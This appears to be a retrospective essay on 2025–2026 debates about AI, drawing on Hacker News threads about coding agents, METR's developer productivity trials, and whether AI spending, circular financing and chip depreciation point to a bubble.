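*Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025) describes how the ban lost support over the next seven weeks. At the end of June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn proposed a five-year version with exceptions for laws such as those protecting children. Their version also made federal broadband money depend on states giving up their AI laws. Blackburn then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to delete the ban entirely, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1 in a session that ran overnight into 1 July.

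In December 2025 President Trump tried another approach, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States have kept legislating. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and that New York and Illinois will have similar laws in effect at the start of 2027. The Illinois law also requires annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

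### How a coding agent works

A coding agent adds code to a project and checks whether it works, steps that a programmer using a chatbot does by hand. The user describes a task, and a controlling program sends it to an LLM with a list of permitted actions, such as searching files, editing them or running a command. The model requests one of these actions, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop continues until the model reports that the work is finished or needs an answer from the user. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of this kind in Cursor, a popular code editor.

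The loop helps with LLMs' well-known tendency to invent things. Suppose a model calls a function that doesn't exist. With a chatbot, the programmer discovers this later and has to go back and point it out. An agent runs the code, gets an error naming the missing function, looks up the real one and tries again. But the loop catches only mistakes that some check can detect. A program that charges sales tax twice will run without an error, and the agent will notice only if a test covers the tax.

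### Ptacek's essay and its thread

On 2 June Thomas Ptacek, a programmer at the hosting company Fly.io, published *My AI Skeptic Friends Are All Nuts*. He argued that people who had tried LLMs six months earlier, or had only pasted code from a chatbot, had not tried what serious users were doing. He said that agents compile and test the code they write, so invented functions had largely stopped being a problem. He answered the complaint that LLMs write bad code by saying that programmers have always been responsible for the code they merge into the main version of a program. Willison (2025) quotes his view that reading other people's code is part of the job, and that anyone who can't cope with an LLM's dull, repetitive code lacks a skill. Ptacek accepted that the technology might put programmers out of work, but said that programmers had always automated other people's jobs.

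Fly.io had a commercial interest in agents. Its post *Our Best Customers Are Now Robots* describes how AI coding services were renting large numbers of its virtual machines. This interest is a reason to check Ptacek's claims, but it doesn't refute them.

The essay drew 695 comments in two hours, and its thread had 2,229 points after a day. sneak began with thanks and boasted, "I was a 3-4x programmer before. Now I'm a 9-15x programmer". FridgeSeal joked about going from 4x to 500x by running all the agents at once and having a different one review the code. ofjcihen added another agent to check the reviewer, and tsimionescu added sales, accounting and legal agents. Ptacek, who posts as tptacek, asked in earnest why anyone would do this instead of reading the code. sneak thought the joke wasn't far from what was coming.

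sneak's more modest claim was that their output of good code had tripled. sneak reported writing a detailed description of the program, having the agent ask about anything missing, and then letting it make a list of tasks and start on them. The results were small personal projects that sneak had put off for years. nico found that on a new project the agent did a lot at first but needed more and more guidance as the code grew. Both accounts can be true, and they suggest that sneak's threefold gain would not carry over to a large, old program.

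ryandrake complained that people called AI either a useless fad or more important than fire, with no room in the middle. ryandrake had tried GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the programmer types, and found it "kind of neat-o". sneak answered that Copilot was a poor yardstick, having just spent $600 in a month on Claude through Cursor and judged it worth two or three times that. ryandrake was willing to be proved wrong, but not for half a mortgage payment, and settled on Cursor's free trial. It was one of the more useful exchanges in the thread, because the two had been judging different products.

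The most important disagreement was about reading code. grey-area asked, with some sarcasm, why another agent shouldn't do the reading, since Ptacek recommended LLMs for tedious work and reading code is more tedious than writing it. sneak granted that reading may be harder than writing but said it was faster. An agent saves time only if instructing it, waiting for it, reading its code and correcting it take less time in total than writing the code would have, and nobody in the exchange had measured this.

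Ludicity's *Contra Ptacek's Terrible Article On AI* attacked the evidence in Ptacek's essay. Ludicity asked why, if experience from six months ago no longer counts, enthusiasts sounded exactly the same six months ago. Ludicity had watched videos of people programming with AI and thought it looked useful for some tedious problems but nowhere near many times faster. Ptacek had quoted a friend who said that colleagues without AI seemed to be standing still, and had added that the friend had no reason to lie. Ludicity replied that people can be sincerely wrong about how fast they are working, and gave the example of an acquaintance who said an agent had spent five hours failing to fix some tests.

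The rebuttal is weaker on Ptacek's central claim. Ludicity conceded that LLMs can find in seconds a mistake that would take a person hours to find, and an anecdote about a stuck agent is no better evidence than one about a delighted friend. But the rebuttal's point about self-deception was good, and a trial published on 10 July measured the effect.

### The METR trial

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. They had worked on these projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each programmer listed fixes and improvements their project needed and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used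 Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and recorded their screens.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Becker and colleagues found that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it and believed after the study that they had needed 80, but they had needed 119. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting 61 and 62 minutes respectively.

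The simple averages showed a bigger slowdown, of 34%. But the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, by the programmers' own estimates, so the researchers adjusted for difficulty. The 95% confidence interval around the adjusted figure runs from 2% to 39%, or from 102 to 139 minutes in the example. The evidence that there was a slowdown is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its exact size.

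In the recordings, programmers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it on prompts, waiting and reading the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Checking and cleaning up its output took 9% of their time, about 11 of the 119 minutes, so grey-area had been right that reading takes real time. They were also idle a little more. A commenter in the main Hacker News thread on the trial thought the idle time might explain why they felt faster, since an hour with a coffee break in it feels like less work.

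### Objections and replies

Some readers dismissed the result because the study had only 16 participants. The small sample is less of a problem for the question METR asked, because every programmer did tasks of both kinds and served as their own comparison. But it seriously limits how well the result applies to anyone else, and METR warns against generalizing in the paper.

Simon Willison argued on Hacker News that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than people expect. He noted in his post about the trial that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor. A quarter of all participants got faster with AI, including the only one with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience. Nate Rush (narush), a co-author of the study, replied that earlier studies had found gains among people with no more practice, so inexperience could not explain why this study's result differed. More than 90% of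 the participants had used LLMs before, and participants showed no clear improvement over their first eight tasks. Rush added that testing only experts would pose its own problem, because people who rely on AI every day may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look better in the comparison.

Rush accepted that some skills might appear only after hundreds of hours, which the trial could not test. Willison's theory therefore remains possible, though the evidence for it is a single fast programmer. Some people suspected that METR had forced participants to use AI on unsuitable tasks. Rush answered that using it was optional, and that participants didn't use it in about 16% of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. He could not rule out that being in a study had led them to use it more than usual.

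Whiles's *AI slows down open source developers. Peter Naur can teach us why* offered an explanation for the slowdown and got its own thread. Naur, a Danish computer scientist, had argued in the 1980s that a programmer's real product is a theory of the program, an understanding of why it is the way it is and how it can change. The code records only part of this theory. Whiles argued that METR's participants had spent years building such theories, which the LLM lacked. Explaining a theory in writing is slow and loses a good deal of it, so the developers gave up their main advantage whenever they handed over a task.

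If this explanation is right, AI should slow people down most on the code they know best. The trial found this pattern, although its subgroups were too small to prove it. Whiles exaggerated in writing that an LLM never asks clarifying questions, because Cursor's agent could ask them and sneak's method depended on such questions. Rush thought Whiles had found one of at least five causes.

Naur's argument also suggests that an agent may speed up someone working on unfamiliar code but cause problems later, because that person never learns how the program works. In a May thread, *Ask HN: Anyone struggling to get value out of coding LLMs?*, joshstrange had yet to see an AI-built app that didn't "collapse under it's own weight" after enough rounds of changes. A commenter on the METR trial described the same pattern, in which two months of work was done in a weekend but left a mess that neither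 the person nor the model could improve. METR timed single tasks of about two hours, so its trial could not have detected whether this happens.

### What later measurements found

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and published the results the following February (METR, 2026). The original programmers now took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, so on these figures alone, AI might have made no difference.

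METR considers the data unreliable, partly because the keenest AI users stayed away. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

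*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This supports METR's reading, since those are the tasks people were holding back from the experiment. The size of the gain also matters outside software companies. A 4% cut in time means working 1.04 times as fast, which is the low case in Kokotajlo's forecast of automated coding.

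By late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Willison (2026) explains that most changes to his own projects now arrive as proposals written by Claude Code or Codex, two widely used agents, and that he has them revised until they are ready to merge. Agents also build whole systems, which kubb had ruled out in April. Willison gives the example of an Amazon program that imitates the company's cloud services on a programmer's own computer. A very large group of agents wrote it and saved 29,684 changes in the first three weeks.

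That number measures how much agents can produce, not how good the output is. Becker and colleagues had avoided counting changes because the count can rise without any more useful work getting done. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu writes that agents still do things that would get a person fired immediately, and jokes that his response is to start a thousand more. Ptacek's rule that programmers are responsible for what they merge still applies, but nobody can read 1,400 changes a day, so programmers increasingly have to rely on tests and other agents to check the code.

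## August to December: whether AI was a bubble

Running thousands of agents takes many chips, and from August 2025 the big AI threads on Hacker News turned to who would pay for them. Large technology companies planned to invest $400 billion that year, according to Bryant's *AI Bubble Is Ignoring Michael Burry's Fears* (2025), and a large part of that was for Nvidia's chips. A commenter called humanizersequel estimated that OpenAI was taking in about $1 billion a month.

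People who called AI a bubble meant at least four different things. Some thought the models had stopped improving, some that businesses got no return from using them, some that AI companies were funding one another's sales, and some that the shares were too expensive. Each of these can be true without the others. If models stopped improving, their makers could save the cost of training the next one and might turn a profit. Models could also keep improving while competition held prices too low for anyone to make money. A supplier that lends to its customers can be repaid in full. And a sound company can be a bad investment if its shares are too expensive. Cisco, the example from January's Nvidia thread, stayed profitable after the dot-com crash, but its shares took nearly 24 years to recover, as Dubach notes in *Michael Burry's $379 Newsletter*.

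### Had progress stalled?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. The launch thread had 1,700 points and 1,983 comments after about 15 hours, according to primaprashant's *Hacker News Discussion Summary* (2025). One user felt that the race between laboratories had never been so close and, like zurfer in April, doubted that one company would pull away. A close race is not evidence that AI had stopped improving, because laboratories can stay close whether progress is fast or slow. The name GPT-5 had raised expectations. The model was a big improvement on GPT-4, but OpenAI had released several models in between, and people compared GPT-5 with the one they had just been using.

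Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla, gave the doubters a better argument in October. ctoth submitted Karpathy's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel under the title *Andrej Karpathy – It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, and a day later the thread had 932 points and 821 comments. Willison explains in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of "agent", something like an employee or intern whom a company could hire.

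Imnimo quoted Karpathy's phrase for the difficulty, "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine takes about as much work as the one before. Tesla had gained two or three in Karpathy's five years there. The nines matter because errors accumulate over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish about 90% of the time. Agents that run tests do repair some mistakes, so they finish real tasks more often than this.

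FloorEgg thought models also needed a way to keep learning after training. simonh had made a related complaint, that LLMs cannot engage with the world and learn by acting on it. skissane replied that an agent can keep a file of lessons and read it before each job, and TheOtherHobbes answered that the file would soon outgrow what the model can read at once. Much of the remaining discussion was about whether an LLM that calls the night sky beautiful can mean it.

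Karpathy's ten-year forecast runs to 2035, so it is too early to judge. The claim that progress had stalled was wrong, as the mathematics results of 2026 show. But better models do not guarantee profits. In a December thread, Aperocky thought that current LLMs did not justify the spending, though the chance of AGI might. criddell doubted even that, reasoning that if AGI spread quickly to every company, nobody could charge much for what it produced.

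### The 95% figure

On 18 August amirkabbara submitted *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing*, which had 206 points and 168 comments three days later. It linked to Estrada's *MIT report* (2025), a Fortune article about a study by MIT's NANDA initiative. The researchers interviewed 150 business leaders, surveyed 350 employees and analyzed 300 public AI projects, according to the summary beSpacific reprinted in *MIT report*. They found that about 5% of pilots led to rapid revenue growth, while most had little or no measurable effect on profits.

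K0nserv had come to think that LLMs suit work where missed problems and false alarms both do little harm. jbreckmckye agreed and concluded that AI was "a good $50 billion industry but not a $5 trillion industry".

The study was weak evidence for such a widely repeated number. Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast on global problems, called it opaque, conflicted and barely scrutinized, and thought it had contributed to a fall in technology shares. Rapid revenue growth is also a demanding test for a trial project, and a tool that saves the accounts department an hour a day would fail it. But the researchers had good reason to look at profits instead of asking people whether AI helped, since the programmers in METR's trial had felt faster while working more slowly. A careful conclusion is that few companies in mid-2025 could find the benefit in their accounts. That does not tell an investor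 whether AI companies will make money, because customers also pay for pilots that fail.

### When a supplier funds its customer

On 22 September Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems drawing 10 gigawatts of power. meetpateltech submitted *OpenAI and Nvidia announce partnership to deploy 10GW of Nvidia systems*, which drew 469 points and 624 comments in four days. fufxufxutc called the deal "round tripping", a shady practice in which a company invests in a customer so that the customer will buy its product.

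rsstack gave an example. A company sells goods that cost it $10 to customer A for $100. It invests the $90 profit in customer B, who spends the $90 on more goods, which cost $9 to make. The company reports sales of $190, although only $100 came in from outside.

Aurornis replied that the company also owns part of customer B. After both sales the company has $81 in cash and $90 in shares, which matches its reported profit of $171. That profit is real if B thrives, but if B fails, the shares are worthless and $90 of the profit disappears. The company would still be only $9 worse off than if it had never dealt with B, because it gave up only the cost of making the goods. Such a deal therefore risks little money for a supplier with high margins. The people at risk are those who bought the supplier's shares because of the reported $171 profit.

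creddit objected to the accusation of fraud, since round tripping properly means a transaction with no economic substance, and here Nvidia would make real chips that OpenAI would use. Nvidia had also announced the deal in public. creddit was right about this. GuB-42 compared it to a car dealer lending a buyer the price of the car. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a driver's wages do not depend on the car market, whereas OpenAI's ability to pay and Nvidia's sales both depend on demand for AI. nmfisher added that OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, so nobody could check the price Nvidia was paying.

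The circular share of the demand depends on the cost of a data center. udkl estimated $10 billion for half a gigawatt, or $200 billion for the whole 10-gigawatt project, so Nvidia's $100 billion would cover half. At the $80 billion per gigawatt that IBM's chief executive used in December, the project would cost $800 billion and Nvidia would cover an eighth. Two weeks after the Nvidia deal, OpenAI agreed to buy chips from Nvidia's rival AMD and could receive AMD shares in return, as Bloomberg described in *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025).

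TheAlchemist, who remembered 2000, asked why the money wasn't coming from outside if this was such a good business. A commenter in a short October thread, *Is circular finance a red flag?*, similarly read the deals as a sign of uncertain returns, not fraud. crowcroft was less worried because Nvidia was buying shares rather than lending. A fall in share prices hurts the owner, but a default may also bring down the lender.

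### How long does a chip last?

In November Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before 2008, attacked the way technology companies account for chips. Companies depreciate equipment, which means they subtract its cost from profit gradually over the years they expect to use it. A longer expected life means a smaller cost each year and a higher reported profit.

Suppose a company buys $100 billion of chips that earn $40 billion a year after power and other running costs.

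| | Written off over three years | Written off over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost charged each year | $33.3 billion | $16.7 billion |
| Reported profit in each of the first three years | $6.7 billion | $23.3 billion |
| Value still on the books after three years | $0 | $50 billion |

The cash is the same in both columns. If the chips go on earning for six years, the cautious company reports its missing profit later. If they are useless after three, the optimistic company must write off $50 billion at once, which cuts the $70 billion profit it reported to $20 billion. Growth hides the problem for longer. If a company buys another $100 billion of chips every year, its third-year charge is only $50 billion on the six-year schedule, against $100 billion on the three-year one, and the two charges are not equal until the sixth year.

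Slashdot's *The Accounting Uproar Over How Fast an AI Chip Depreciates* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Microsoft had lengthened their depreciation periods from three years in 2020 to six. Amazon had also moved to six, then went back to five for some equipment. Burry called such extensions "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". But the companies disclose the periods they use, and the effect on profit was still small. Meta's change added $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2025, less than 4% of its pretax profit of more than $60 billion. Burry's argument was much stronger as a warning about later years, when depreciation on the purchases of 2025 and 2026 would appear in the accounts.

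keeda answered that even nine-year-old generations of Nvidia chips were still in high demand, and had to concede that this evidence left out how many chips fail. Octoth0rpe saw no reason to throw a working chip away at five years, since it could run older models at a discount for little more than the cost of power and floor space. That is true while chips are scarce. Power can be scarce too, though, and elbasti, who works in the industry, explained that a data center's power supply is more or less fixed once someone has built it. An owner who can't get more electricity may scrap a working chip to make room for one that does more with the same power. Nobody will know whether six years was right for the chips of 2025 until 2031.

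### Eight trillion dollars

Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, argued against the spending on AI data centers. He estimated that plans across the industry came to about $8 trillion, and that investors would want roughly $800 billion a year in profit just to cover the interest. The thread *IBM CEO says there is 'no way' spending on AI data centers*, posted on 2 December, had 673 points a day later. Several people replied by listing technologies that IBM had failed to foresee, which didn't address his arithmetic.

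pjdesno thought Krishna had been too kind. If half of the $8 trillion goes on equipment that lasts five years, replacing it costs another $800 billion a year. (pjdesno wrote "million", but the sum works only in billions.) koliber tried dividing the interest among customers and got about $3,000 a year for every American adult, or $150 for every adult in the world. Other readers pointed out that koliber had typed $8 billion for the interest instead of $800 billion, and koliber added a warning that all the results were a hundred times too low. In fact the results were right, because the division had used the correct figure all along. With pjdesno's replacements the cost doubles to about $300 per adult worldwide, which is a lot to expect from people who mostly use a free chatbot, but less absurd if employers pay.

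The $8 trillion is the weakest part of the calculation. mbreese was sure that companies would never build everything they had announced, if only for lack of electricity, and wmf noted that other laboratories were not planning to spend on OpenAI's scale. Interest of 10% is also high for companies as rich as Google. Krishna had shown that the announced plans did not make financial sense, but not that the data centers already under construction would lose money.

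### Chips and fiber

Commenters in nearly every thread brought up the dot-com crash. aanet recalled that telephone equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers the money to buy their equipment, and were dragged down with those customers in 2001 and 2002. Network companies had also buried far more optical fiber than anyone needed. alephnerd argued that the cheap capacity they left behind made cloud computing and online shopping possible, and expected an AI crash to be useful in the same way. In the IBM thread, rmoriz recalled that the people who got rich from this capacity were those who bought the networks from bankrupt companies.

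The parallel holds for the financing and for the distinction between a technology and its shares, but not for how long the assets last. kimixa pointed out that digging the trenches was the expensive part of a fiber network, and that an owner can replace the equipment at either end decades later without digging again. In an AI data center, most of the money goes on the chips, which age fastest. A buyer in bankruptcy court would get a building, a cooling system and a valuable power connection, but might have to buy new chips.

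The other difference favors the AI companies. Much of the fiber lay unused for years, whereas the large cloud companies had been telling investors for several quarters that they could not keep up with demand. The shortage showed that the chips were in use, but it did not prove that final customers would pay the full cost, because some of the demand came from AI companies spending investors' money.

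By November 2025 American shares cost more than 40 times their average inflation-adjusted earnings of the previous ten years, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a level they had reached only once before, in the dot-com boom. locallost defended Nvidia, saying that its price had risen tenfold in three years but its earnings had kept pace. That was a good answer to anyone who thought the price rested on hope alone, but an incomplete one, because Nvidia's earnings depend on how long its customers keep spending.

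### The accounts in late 2026

Revenue has grown faster than the skeptics expected. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. That is roughly four times what humanizersequel had estimated 14 months earlier, and as much as jbreckmckye had imagined for the whole industry. Todd counted $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by July, whereas superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the total is approximate.

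The best recent news for the skeptics is in the same Fortune article, which shows that OpenAI's figure had barely moved in two months, although the company says it is growing rapidly. OpenAI also loses more than it takes in. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) gives an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. In the Nvidia thread, theptip had argued that OpenAI would be profitable if it stopped training new models, and mgh95 had replied that it couldn't stop, because rivals would copy its models and undercut it. So far OpenAI has kept training new models, as mgh95 predicted, though its losses don't prove theptip wrong about the cost of serving customers.

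Spending has grown too. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, by Tom's Hardware's count, and plan to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Spread over six years, that single year's $740 billion comes to $123 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic's combined sales in July. The comparison is rough because the four companies also use their data centers for advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. Together with Oracle, they have committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026), and Alphabet and Meta now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. In 2025 winddude could fairly say that these companies had massive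 profits to build with, but that defense is now weaker.

Circular financing has grown and now includes guarantees as well as share purchases. The Nightly (2026) reports that in January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it was "ridiculous" to call the company's investment in CoreWeave, a data center business, circular, because the money was a small share of what CoreWeave would have to raise. By July Nvidia had announced more than $540 billion of similar deals that year. Its shares fell about 4.5% that month on reports that it might guarantee $250 billion for an OpenAI data center in Ohio (Axios, *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in August that the final agreement capped Nvidia's obligation at $105 billion. A guarantee is riskier than the share purchase that crowcroft had defended, because a guarantor has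 to find new money when its customer runs out, while an investor can lose only what it has already paid.

The outside money TheAlchemist asked about has since come, and much of it is borrowed. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and still considered share prices stretched on some measures despite recent falls, but it did not predict a crash. It is as uncertain as it was in 2025 whether the profits will arrive. If they don't, lenders as well as shareholders will now lose money.
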